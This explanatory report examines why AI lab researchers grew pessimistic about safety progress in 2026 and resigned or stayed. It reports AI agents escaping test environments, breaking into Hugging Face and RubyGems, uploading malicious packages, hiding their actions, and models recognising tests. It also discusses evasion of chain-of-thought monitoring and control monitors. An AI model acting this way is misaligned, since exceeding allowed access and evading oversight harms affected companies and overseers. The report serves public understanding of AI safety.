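# Pessimism About AI Safety Progress Among Researchers, and Its Part in Their Departures from AI Labs

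## Who counts as an insider, and what they are judging

People who work at the companies building the most capable AI systems disagree about whether safety research is keeping up with research on making those systems more powerful. Some who think it is falling behind have resigned and said so publicly. Others share that view but have stayed, and still others think safety work is going better than they had expected.

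In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two senior colleagues, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly confirmed parts of what he had written while still employed there. The three seem to share a similar fear, but only Coxon left because of it. How many people inside these companies share it, and are they right? Does it explain why researchers leave, or do most of them leave for ordinary reasons? How far should outsiders rely on what insiders say?

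### Insiders and their vocabulary

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, that trains the most capable AI models. These companies are called labs by habit, but they are businesses, and in September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. "Frontier" has no precise boundary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes it only as "particularly capable general-purpose AI", a standard that rises whenever someone trains a better model.

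An insider is a current or former employee of a frontier lab, whether or not they ever worked on safety. Insiders therefore see quite different things. Coxon worked on training, so he saw up close how fast the models were improving. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic and presumably knows more about what safety researchers can and cannot yet do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is also an insider, and unlike the other two he can decide how fast the company goes. Academics, investors and independent testers are outsiders, even when a lab shows them its private records.

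Insiders use "capabilities" for what an AI system can do, and also for the research that extends it, as in "she works on capabilities". Alignment means getting a system to act reliably on the intentions and values its makers meant it to have. Monitoring means checking what a model does, and the reasoning it shows, to catch bad behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), alignment makes a harmful action less likely, monitoring detects the action and lets staff respond, and security measures limit what the system can reach. If a lab is good at monitoring but poor at alignment, its models misbehave often but staff find out quickly.

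Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work. Much of the worry is about this future system, because researchers who can check and correct a model's work today might be unable to check the work of something far better at it than they are. One way of getting there is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round. Insiders treat this as a near prospect. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" begins with the claim that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and 1,224 lab employees had signed it when Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* in July 2026. RSI could also speed up safety work. Nolan reported that executives at both OpenAI and Anthropic hope more powerful models will work out how to make their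 successors safe, an idea known as automated alignment research. Whether that hope is reasonable is one of the main disagreements between optimists and pessimists.

P(doom) is a person's own stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and there is no standard method for calculating it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity and the collapse of civilisation under "doom", but speakers differ over which of these they count. Estimates range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy), the contrast that opens *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). They can also cover different periods. Hubinger's figure, above 10%, is for AI killing all humans within the next decade, while another person's 10% might cover the whole century and include futures in which humanity survives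 but is permanently disempowered.

Two researchers can give the same p(doom) for opposite reasons. Suppose, to simplify, that p(doom) is the chance that somebody builds superintelligence multiplied by the chance that building it ends in catastrophe. One hypothetical researcher thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of being built and a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe if it is, which gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. Another puts those chances at 80% and 12.5%, which gives 0.8 × 0.125 = 10%. The first researcher is much more pessimistic about making superintelligence safe, despite thinking it less likely to be built.

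### The incidents and pauses of summer 2026

Much of what insiders said that autumn refers to events in July and August. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. During an internal test, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had left their closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, which OpenAI had not named when Forlini (2026) wrote *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), those models had not broken out, because a third party's test environment had been connected to the internet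 by mistake. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident. It had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but after reviewing all four it judged that the models had behaved worse than any it had previously reported on. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, documented 19 unsanctioned actions in its own trials, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model, and that Meta reported behaviour similar to OpenAI's. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that its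 own safety policy rates as critical. On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks and had since restarted most of it.

These were partial pauses. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training throughout, and told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August, ten days after its announcement. Forlini described OpenAI's pause as the first time the company had paused any part of its development over safety, which helps explain why people on every side of the argument cite it.

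### Four separate judgements

An insider who says "I'm worried about AI safety" may be making any of four judgements, and listeners easily take one for another.

One judgement is about the size of the risk, meaning how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. A hypothetical data engineer who tells her friends there is a one in ten chance that AI will kill everyone by 2040 is making this judgement, and she can make it without knowing anything about alignment research.

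The state of safety methods is a more technical question. An alignment researcher might say that his team can get a chatbot to refuse to help with a burglary almost every time, but that nobody can tell whether a model is honest when it has noticed it is being tested. He is describing what present techniques can and cannot do, without yet judging whether disaster is likely.

People often confuse this judgement, which is about a level, with one about a rate, namely how fast safety methods improve relative to capabilities. A hypothetical manager might report that her safety team learned more this year than in the three years before, but that the models improved by even more, so the gap has widened since January. She is optimistic about the methods but pessimistic about the pace. Anthropic's account of its own spring includes a small real example. The company was producing training environments,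 the practice tasks on which models learn, faster than its systems could vet them for flaws. In April it froze changes to them for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems. Whether a lab is falling behind therefore depends partly on how fast it chooses to go, so the judgement about pace overlaps with the last judgement.

Insiders can judge their employer's conduct separately from how dangerous AI is. If a company promises to run a set of tests before every launch and then skips them to beat a rival, an engineer's complaint about this is valid whether the worst that could have happened was human extinction or a leak of customers' addresses.

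A person can easily be pessimistic on some of these four judgments and not on others. The alignment researcher might put the risk at 10%, perhaps down from 30% two years ago, and think that methods are improving fast. The engineer might think talk of extinction is silly but still consider his employer careless. Somebody else might believe that safety methods are poor but not blame her employer, because no other company has better ones. And a person who expects superintelligence in 2100, if ever, can agree that safety research is far behind without worrying about it.

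Real statements mix the judgements too. Coxon saw the same risk at both companies but criticised their conduct differently. He wrote that staff at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while staff at Anthropic understood it well and were racing anyway. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, was also judging conduct when he called the August pauses "a good first step" in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). He added that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing, which is partly about what the companies had managed to build.

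Pessimism about safety progress, strictly speaking, means thinking that safety methods are inadequate or are advancing more slowly than capabilities. A resignation over an employer's conduct is therefore weak evidence that those methods have stalled, and a high p(doom) alone does not show that its holder is about to resign. The difference between judging methods and judging conduct also affects whether an insider is whistleblowing, which Bengio and colleagues define as a member of an organisation disclosing illegal or unethical activities inside it. Complaints about conduct can fit that definition. A forecast that alignment research will not be ready in time is an expert opinion, and the person giving it may not be accusing anyone.

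### Surveys, letters, signed statements and anonymous accounts

Outsiders learn what insiders think from four main kinds of evidence, each with its own blind spot.

A survey can show the range of opinion among the people who answered it, but not among those who didn't, and its results depend on how the question was worded. In 2023 a survey asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the same question for the audience of an event at Harvard, where the median answer before the event was in the 40 to 60% range. The wording differed a little and AI had advanced in between, but the most likely explanation for most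 of the gap is that people who attend an event about AI catastrophe are already worried about it. Neither figure represents the views of everyone who knows about AI.

People who sign an open letter do not necessarily agree with all of it. In spring 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 people, nearly all of them early signatories, and heard back from 37. Almost none had signed with much hope of an actual pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". But the respondents shared a feeling that development was moving too fast and that somebody ought to say so publicly. They were volunteers,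 mostly from outside the frontier labs, so the result does not apply directly to the lab employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026. It is still a good reason to look at what that letter, which Amodei signed, called for: US government help in building a way to slow development if that became necessary. A person could want that while thinking that safety work is going well.

A signed statement gives one person's reasoning in their own words and lets others hold them to account for it, but it cannot show how common the view is. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. That figure measures readership and doesn't show how many other researchers at Anthropic agreed with him. Signed statements also carry some caution, as when Marks prefaced his by saying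 that he was speaking for himself and not for the company.

Anonymous accounts to journalists can bring out worries that people won't voice under their own names, but readers cannot check who is speaking, how much that person saw, or why they are talking. Axios cited "a source familiar" for the claim that the Hugging Face incident had begun a broader shift in thinking at the labs about how to build larger models safely. That claim would deserve different weight coming from a safety researcher, a public relations officer or an investor. People do have reasons to stay anonymous. In 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter, six of them anonymously, and The Hill quoted their complaint that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns". They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements, which forbid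 former employees to criticise the company, to block criticism about risk. Because such agreements restrict only criticism, the public record may understate the pessimism inside the labs. Reporters, though, have more use for an alarmed source than a contented one, which pushes the record the other way.

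## Researchers who left because safety work was falling behind

Most of the reasons researchers have given for resigning over safety fit into one argument with four premises. The premises are that far more capable AI systems are close, that nobody can reliably align them, that competition keeps the companies from slowing down until somebody can, and that anyone who stays either helps build something dangerous or lends the company credibility it hasn't earned. If all four are true, leaving starts to look like the decent thing to do. Few of these researchers argue for every premise, and they emphasize different ones.

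### The argument for leaving

The researchers who left spend little time arguing that powerful systems are close. In the resignation thread that Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, printed almost in full, Coxon wrote "These will soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything". His evidence was that everyone had watched AI improve at such things and that progress wasn't slowing. Joe Benton wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that AI agents smarter than anyone alive could arrive in about two years. He added that if AI systems learn to improve themselves, progress could go "from merely fast to uncontrollable".

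The argument doesn't depend on this premise being certain. Somebody who gave it a one-in-four chance might still be uneasy about taking part. But it does depend on the systems being fairly near. If they were thirty years off, there would be time to develop safety methods, and the obvious choice for a safety researcher would be to stay and develop them.

Today's models mostly behave tolerably, so the claim that nobody can align AI models is mainly about future ones. Coxon asked other researchers whether they wanted to start "a superintelligent RL [reinforcement learning] run without a rigorous understanding of its mind". In the interview behind Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that models noticing when somebody is testing them was now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". This is a problem because labs check alignment largely by testing, and if a model behaves well only because it recognises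 a test, the lab doesn't learn how it behaves the rest of the time. More capable models are presumably better at spotting tests, so the results may be least informative for the models that matter most.

Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team in August. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) According to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026), he accepted that safe self-improving AI could bring major benefits, but said that researchers did not know how to make it reliably safe. He cited reports from that summer of models working together, hacking organisations, hiding what they had done and manipulating people. None of these incidents seemed to him a major threat in itself, but he doubted that systems that do such things are safe enough to begin designing their successors. A flaw in one model might survive through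 several generations of successors before anybody notices, and by then it might be too late to correct.

Benton is firmest about competition, which he thinks "pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety" because falling behind would hurt it too much. This is a familiar problem in economics. A company that spends an extra month on a safety problem bears the whole loss from the delay but shares the benefit of a safer industry with everyone, including its rivals. So each company does less safety work than it would if they had all agreed to do more, and this can happen even if every chief executive is sincerely frightened of the risks.

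Coxon's evidence on this point is weaker than the tone of his thread suggests. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors. He expected that it would, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". This prediction about incentives is plausible, but he had worked at the company for only four months. He also thought the race was partly imagined, and described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which made pushing ahead easier to justify.

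Neither man believed the race was unstoppable. Coxon was optimistic about coordination and thought the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American labs more likely. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he said might take a temporary ban on improving capabilities. Benton thought engineers could build the technical means to control the pace, but that political will and legal cover were missing, since companies that agreed to restrain themselves together could face antitrust claims. Both assumed that no company would slow down much by itself. Believing the race can be stopped strengthens the case for resigning publicly, because a resignation might then help to change something.

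Whether researchers who think the work is dangerous should leave depends on what staying does. Coxon asked lab researchers whether to "put your head down because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different conditions. He told the Wall Street Journal that he did not want to take part in the industry's race (Queally, 2026). Benton said many safety researchers feel caught, because less conscientious people take their place if they stop, but they "risk participating in enormous harm themselves" if they continue.

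There are at least two ways to judge whether a researcher should resign, and they can lead to different conclusions. On the first, which seems closest to Coxon's view, taking part in something reckless is wrong even if somebody else would have done the same work. On the second, only the outcome counts, so the researcher has to ask who would replace her and what she could do instead. A training researcher who resigns slows capabilities slightly, or not at all if the company quickly hires someone equally good. A safety researcher who resigns may slow safety work, which the researchers who left say is already too slow. Judged by outcomes, the case for resigning is therefore stronger for Coxon than for Benton or Engels, unless those two can do more good from outside. They evidently think they can, since both chose METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems independently.

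Coxon's case does not fit neatly with either reading. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports that, a week before resigning, he had arranged to move from training models to researching how to make them safer. If he had objected only to his personal part in building them, the transfer should have resolved his objection, but he said it did not lift a persistent "feeling of impending doom".

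The worry about credibility applies best to people whose work outsiders rely on. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch. His work didn't make the models more capable, but a journalist or regulator who read one of the reports would reasonably conclude that careful people had examined the product. If the author himself thinks the company isn't careful enough, a good report can reassure readers more than it should.

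### OpenAI in 2024

People were already making most of this argument in 2024, when several people left OpenAI within a year. Their early statements were mainly about the company's conduct, and the claim that nobody could align advanced AI became more prominent as the year went on.

Jan Leike headed alignment at OpenAI and, with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, led its superalignment team, which was supposed to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024. His best-known criticism, reported in Goldman and Kahn (2024), *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, was that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Fast Company Middle East's *Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring ‘safety culture’* quotes him calling his departure "one of the hardest things I have ever done", because learning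 to steer such systems was urgent. According to The American Bazaar, he had disagreed with the leadership about its priorities for some time. He also wrote that he doubted OpenAI was on course to solve these problems and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The company had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had then secured, but Fortune later reported that the team never got it. Leike was therefore criticising both the company's conduct and the pace of its safety research, since a shortage of computing power limits what a team can find out. He moved to Anthropic, where he leads safety research and has become more hopeful about alignment.

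Daniel Kokotajlo worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI. According to Fortune (2024), he joined in 2022 and quit in April 2024. He said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. He later founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

William Saunders, a member of OpenAI's superalignment team who left the company in February 2024, told a US Senate subcommittee that September that nobody knew how to ensure that AGI would be safe and controllable. He said that OpenAI would reply that it was improving, but that he and others who had resigned doubted it would be ready in time. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, left in October and wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other frontier lab, nor the world was ready for it. He did not expect OpenAI's leaders to find this controversial. Brundage's departure is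 a mixed case, because he left largely to have more freedom to research and publish. He later founded an institute that promotes independent auditing of AI companies.

Steven Adler left at about the same time, after four years of safety work, and publicly explained why in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported his warning that the labs were taking a "risky gamble" with humanity. He wrote that no lab had a solution to alignment, and that the faster they raced, the less likely anyone was to find one in time. His concern was the race among labs, whereas Leike had criticized one company's priorities. Adler now writes about AI safety independently.

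### The departures of 2026

The 2026 departures involved three companies, and the people who left had done quite different work.

| Researcher | Work at the lab | Left | Judgements voiced | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Josh Engels | Training science and alignment stress testing, Google DeepMind | About 22 August | Size of the risk; state of methods | METR |
| Joe Benton | Safety research, Anthropic | About 28 August | Size of the risk; conduct of the whole industry | METR |
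| Jacob Coxon | Training models at OpenAI, then Anthropic | 8 September | Size of the risk; conduct; state of methods | Out of the industry |
| Bilal Chughtai | AGI safety and alignment, Google DeepMind | Announced 14 September | Size of the risk; methods' pace against capabilities | Helping more people to work on catastrophic AI risk |
| David Robinson | Safety reports and policy, OpenAI | Autumn | Conduct; methods' pace against capabilities | Essay in The Atlantic |

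Benton and Engels had both left before Coxon posted anything, so his thread didn't cause their departures, although press coverage tended to present these resignations as a chain that he had started. The thread did bring their explanations forward, and perhaps sharpened them. Benton had meant to write about his decision at some point, and says Coxon's resignation made him want to say more right away.

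Reports differ even on the date of the thread. Nolan put it on Monday 7 September, while other outlets said Tuesday or Wednesday. The timestamp encoded in the post's address is a few minutes after 5 p.m. on Tuesday 8 September in San Francisco, when it was already Wednesday in Europe and India.

Coxon, who was 27, had spent his whole career on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model acquires its basic abilities from large amounts of text. Free Press Journal credits him as a core contributor to OpenAI's GPT-4o and as co-author of a study of how neural networks work inside. He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He is therefore a good source on how fast models were improving and on what colleagues at two companies said in private. He had only just moved into safety work, so he is a less obvious authority on whether alignment research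 can succeed.

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. In the thread, he described the push for superintelligence as a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack" (its internal chat). He also said private companies should not be making this kind of decision alone. Even if Anthropic found an alignment method that worked 95% of the time, he could still ask who had given it permission to take the remaining 5% risk on everyone's behalf.

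He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he kept his stake in OpenAI. In November he pledged to donate his equity, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*.

Benton's argument is more about secrecy. According to The Tribune's *Another AI Researcher quits, claims companies racing to build machines* (2026), he had managed Anthropic's Scalable Oversight team, which works on supervising AI whose output people cannot easily check. He wrote that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing, and that outsiders had learned of the Hugging Face incident only because the agents broke out onto the public internet.

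More evidence for this emerged the same week. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) dates to January. On 11 September, the day Benton posted, researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May, uploading hundreds of malicious packages and trying to obtain users' credentials. The first incident took eight months to become public and the second about four. Anthropic had reported three other incidents in July without mentioning the January one, so it had probably overlooked it rather than concealed it, and it later widened its review to about 481 million transcripts. For Benton's purposes an oversight is hardly better, because a company can't warn anyone about an incident it hasn't noticed.

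Benton is less exact about underinvestment, giving no figure for what the companies spend on safety or for what would be enough. He is more specific about disclosure, and wants companies to report their progress towards recursive self-improvement, along with incidents and near misses, and to let independent assessors check that they meet minimum standards. He also thinks that even holding progress at its current speed "could be a win", which suggests his main worry is acceleration. Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as OpenAI's, which he put down partly to luck.

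Benton's choice of METR fits this. METR had published its own investigation of the Hugging Face incident on 26 August, a couple of days before he left Anthropic. He said he wanted to show that independent checks are possible, which is a reason for leaving that has as much to do with the new job as the old one.

Engels also went to METR, and he seems to have had even less to complain about. He had enjoyed his work at Google DeepMind, and he turned down offers from both Anthropic and OpenAI. His profile at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, lists alignment stress testing (deliberately searching for conditions in which a model's good behaviour breaks down) and the science of post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how the finished model behaves. He left because he thought the danger was very high. Kanchwala (2026), in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, reports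 his view that advanced AI could cause serious harm within five years. Of the five, he is the clearest case of someone leaving over the size of the risk and the state of the methods rather than a grievance against his employer.

Chughtai, a colleague on the same side of Google DeepMind, wrote "I earnestly believe that AI has the potential to kill us". He pointed to how much AI had improved since he entered the field in early 2022, and argued that researchers still knew little about how to make AI systems reliably pursue human goals. Kanchwala reports that he also warned that capabilities may be outpacing alignment research. He saw the Hugging Face attack as a possible glimpse of what a superintelligent system might do if it ignored human intentions, and he called on companies to slow down, be more open and coordinate, to give society time to adapt. By contrast, Alex Turner, an alignment researcher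 who writes as turntrout, resigned from Google DeepMind over the sale of AI to the military.

Robinson's statement came later that autumn in an Atlantic essay titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had spent three and a half years at the company. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches and helped to draft the preparedness framework, OpenAI's policy on which dangerous abilities to watch for and how to respond to them.

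He criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, sees what goes wrong, and then strengthens the safeguards. In passages quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he traced the practice to a culture that begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He thought the company was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". According to The Indian Express, he also thought capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' understanding of alignment.

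OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The August pause partly supports this, but it came after OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems. Robinson thinks it is no longer good enough to respond well after something has gone wrong.

Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind earlier for the UK AI Security Institute, gives a less dramatic account of the same technical problem. He expected to swap safety research for advising on policy, but ended up doing a good deal of research. His *Reflections on AISI* describes real progress in AI control, meaning methods for preventing harm even from a model that is not aligned. When the institute began this work, no developer had such defences in place, so researchers could only simulate them in games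 between a defending team and an attacking team. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind. Irving is more doubtful about alignment itself. He planned to work on a portfolio of approaches, and wrote that no single one was all that likely to succeed.

A researcher who doubts every existing safety method may still be fairly hopeful, or may despair, depending on whether he thinks the methods share a weak point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five approaches, each with a 15% chance of working. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. But if all five depend on being able to tell whether a model is being honest, and nobody can do that, they all fail together, and the chance may not be much above 15%.

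### Company culture, competition or the science itself

The researchers who left in 2026 differ most over what stops the companies from slowing down until safety catches up. Coxon and Benton blame the AI race, while Robinson blames the confidence that comes naturally to people who have succeeded by being confident. Chughtai gives more weight to the state of alignment science, which has not produced the understanding that a careful company would need.

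These explanations call for different remedies. If Robinson is right, OpenAI could fix much of the problem by itself. He wants AI companies to draw on safety expertise from fields such as nuclear power and aviation. If Benton is right, no company can do much alone, but an agreement between companies or a law might work. If Chughtai is right, a slowdown would help mainly by giving researchers time to find methods that don't yet exist.

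Anthropic's case is hard to explain by culture alone, because Coxon said that people there understood the stakes well and were racing anyway. But he also called the decision to race hubristic, which sounds a lot like the overconfidence Robinson describes, so perhaps the two men saw the same thing at different companies. Robinson's comparison with aviation also has a problem. Flying became safe over decades partly because investigators studied one crash after another and engineers fixed what they found. This worked because each crash, however terrible, left people who could learn from it, whereas the researchers who left fear an AI accident that would leave no one to learn from it.

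Robinson seems aware of this. Besides outside expertise, he asks for "new science" to make sure that more capable models will choose safely when nobody is looking, and he wants it before anyone builds systems significantly more capable than today's. His views are therefore closer to Chughtai's than the title of his essay suggests, but the two still differ on how much could improve with existing methods. Robinson thinks greater care would make a large difference now. Chughtai gives less reason to expect that, because a careful company that doesn't know how to align a system can do little except decline to build it.

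## Researchers who share that view and stay

Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied to Coxon's thread within a day and agreed with him. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". He wrote this while still at Anthropic, leading work meant to produce that plan.

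Hubinger and Coxon largely agreed on the size of the risk and the state of the methods, but they disagreed about Anthropic's conduct. Coxon had written that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, while Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best. Hubinger's remark about the plan is probably more informative than his estimate of the chance of extinction, because a head of alignment science should know whether his company has a plan. The chance of extinction also depends on rivals and governments, about which he has no special knowledge.

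Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, was blunter about the methods. Nolan quotes him as saying that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". A nudge makes bad behaviour rarer without ruling it out in any given case. If, to use invented figures, training cut the rate of some harmful action from one task in a hundred to one in ten thousand, that would be a big improvement, but a model doing a million tasks a day would still take the action a hundred times a day. That may be tolerable if the action is a rude reply, but not if it is breaking into another company's computers.

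Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Perhaps senior people see more of the evidence. But hiring could also explain the pattern, since Anthropic has long attracted people who worry about AI, and the earliest of them have had the most time to be promoted. The claim is also one person's impression, not based on a count. Still, it is some evidence against the idea that mainly junior staff are worried.

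### Pachocki's case that nobody has solved alignment

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is worried about the speed of the research he runs. Three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and two days before Coxon resigned, he explained in *An Alien Mind* (2026) why he thought no company was ready for what it was about to build.

He starts from how developers make these systems, which is by repeating a simple optimisation step a vast number of times. The result is grown more than designed. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside it, as neuroscientists do in a brain, but they can't fully describe how the whole works. A large training run is therefore an experiment, and its results sometimes surprise the people who ran it.

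Pachocki then divides alignment into goal alignment and value alignment. Goal alignment is whether the AI tries to accomplish the goal a person has set, which includes working out what that person meant. Value alignment is whether it holds to general principles and acts reasonably when its instructions are unclear or conflicting, or the situation is new. If a user asks an agent to fix a slow database, goal alignment makes it try to speed up the database rather than fake the speed report. Value alignment matters when the agent finds a colleague's password in a file and has no instructions about passwords.

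When Pachocki talks about the long-term problem, he mostly means value alignment. He thinks the difficulty is generalisation, or how far what a model learned in training carries over to situations that training did not include. Smarter models are given stranger and harder work, so they spend more of their time in such situations. They also need to keep human values when they believe no human is watching.

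Developers now use two main approaches, and he describes how each fails. One is to reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning. A grader, usually another AI, compares the model's actions with a written specification or "constitution" and adjusts the reward. This works very well on average, but the results depend on what the grader covered. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents seem to have learned a rule against social engineering (tricking people into giving access) without learning the reason for it. They followed the rule but still broke into systems, against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings.

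The other approach relies on pretraining. A model trained on a great deal of human writing gains some idea of how a decent person or a well-behaved AI acts, and developers can strengthen this with specially written data. The approach can fail later if developers train the model hard enough on very difficult objectives. The model can then learn motivated reasoning, using good-sounding thoughts to justify whatever reaches the goal. Pachocki thinks recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model were probably an example.

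Using both approaches together would help most if they failed on different tasks. But both look likely to do badly on the long, difficult and unfamiliar tasks that the companies most want AI to do, because the grader has covered few such situations and the pressure to succeed is strongest there.

Pachocki says Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but he doubts whether alignment will improve fast enough relative to general intelligence.

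He argues that because nobody has a good theory of generalisation, being able to check whether alignment worked may matter even more than the alignment methods. OpenAI's main bet has been to monitor a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. The company rewards the outcome of the reasoning but tries never to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so the model has no direct incentive in training to keep bad intentions out of it. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users in its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to avoid pressure to clean it up.

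He says this tool is getting less reliable, for three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and at manipulating it.
- Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning down.

Pachocki hopes researchers can repair some of this, for example with monitors that read the network's internal activity as well as its text. Still, he expects AI progress to become limited mainly by how much confidence people have in monitoring.

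He thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that other people's AI will be able to break into almost anything, so defenders will need strong, well-aligned AI of their own. He does not think this excuses recklessness, and concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

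The words "for much longer" leave OpenAI free to keep going for now. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that OpenAI reported the same day that it was using 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every day its researchers put in. Pachocki admits that the company steers its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He adds that he doesn't think a great acceleration is the right choice for the research community. The two statements are compatible, since a lab can want a limit on all labs and still keep pace with its competitors until there is one. They would be more convincing if OpenAI always supported such limits. Alex Bores, a New York legislator whom Axios quotes, pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat bills requiring outside audits in states including Massachusetts.

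### A common limit based on perplexity

In November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposed a way to decide when companies should stop. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage it has never seen, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a lower number means better predictions.

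Pachocki reported that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal code and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of e^(−0.99), or about 37%, and GPT-4 about 40%. A model at 0.76, or 47%, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, close to 50%, but doesn't know what they will be, and nobody predicted the earlier ones from the scores.

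He wants developers to agree on a score that nobody will exceed until monitoring reaches a definite milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He thinks AI could cause a rapid series of improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027. Although he decides much of the pace of development himself, he thinks alignment and monitoring are unlikely to progress fast enough to make the full acceleration safe.

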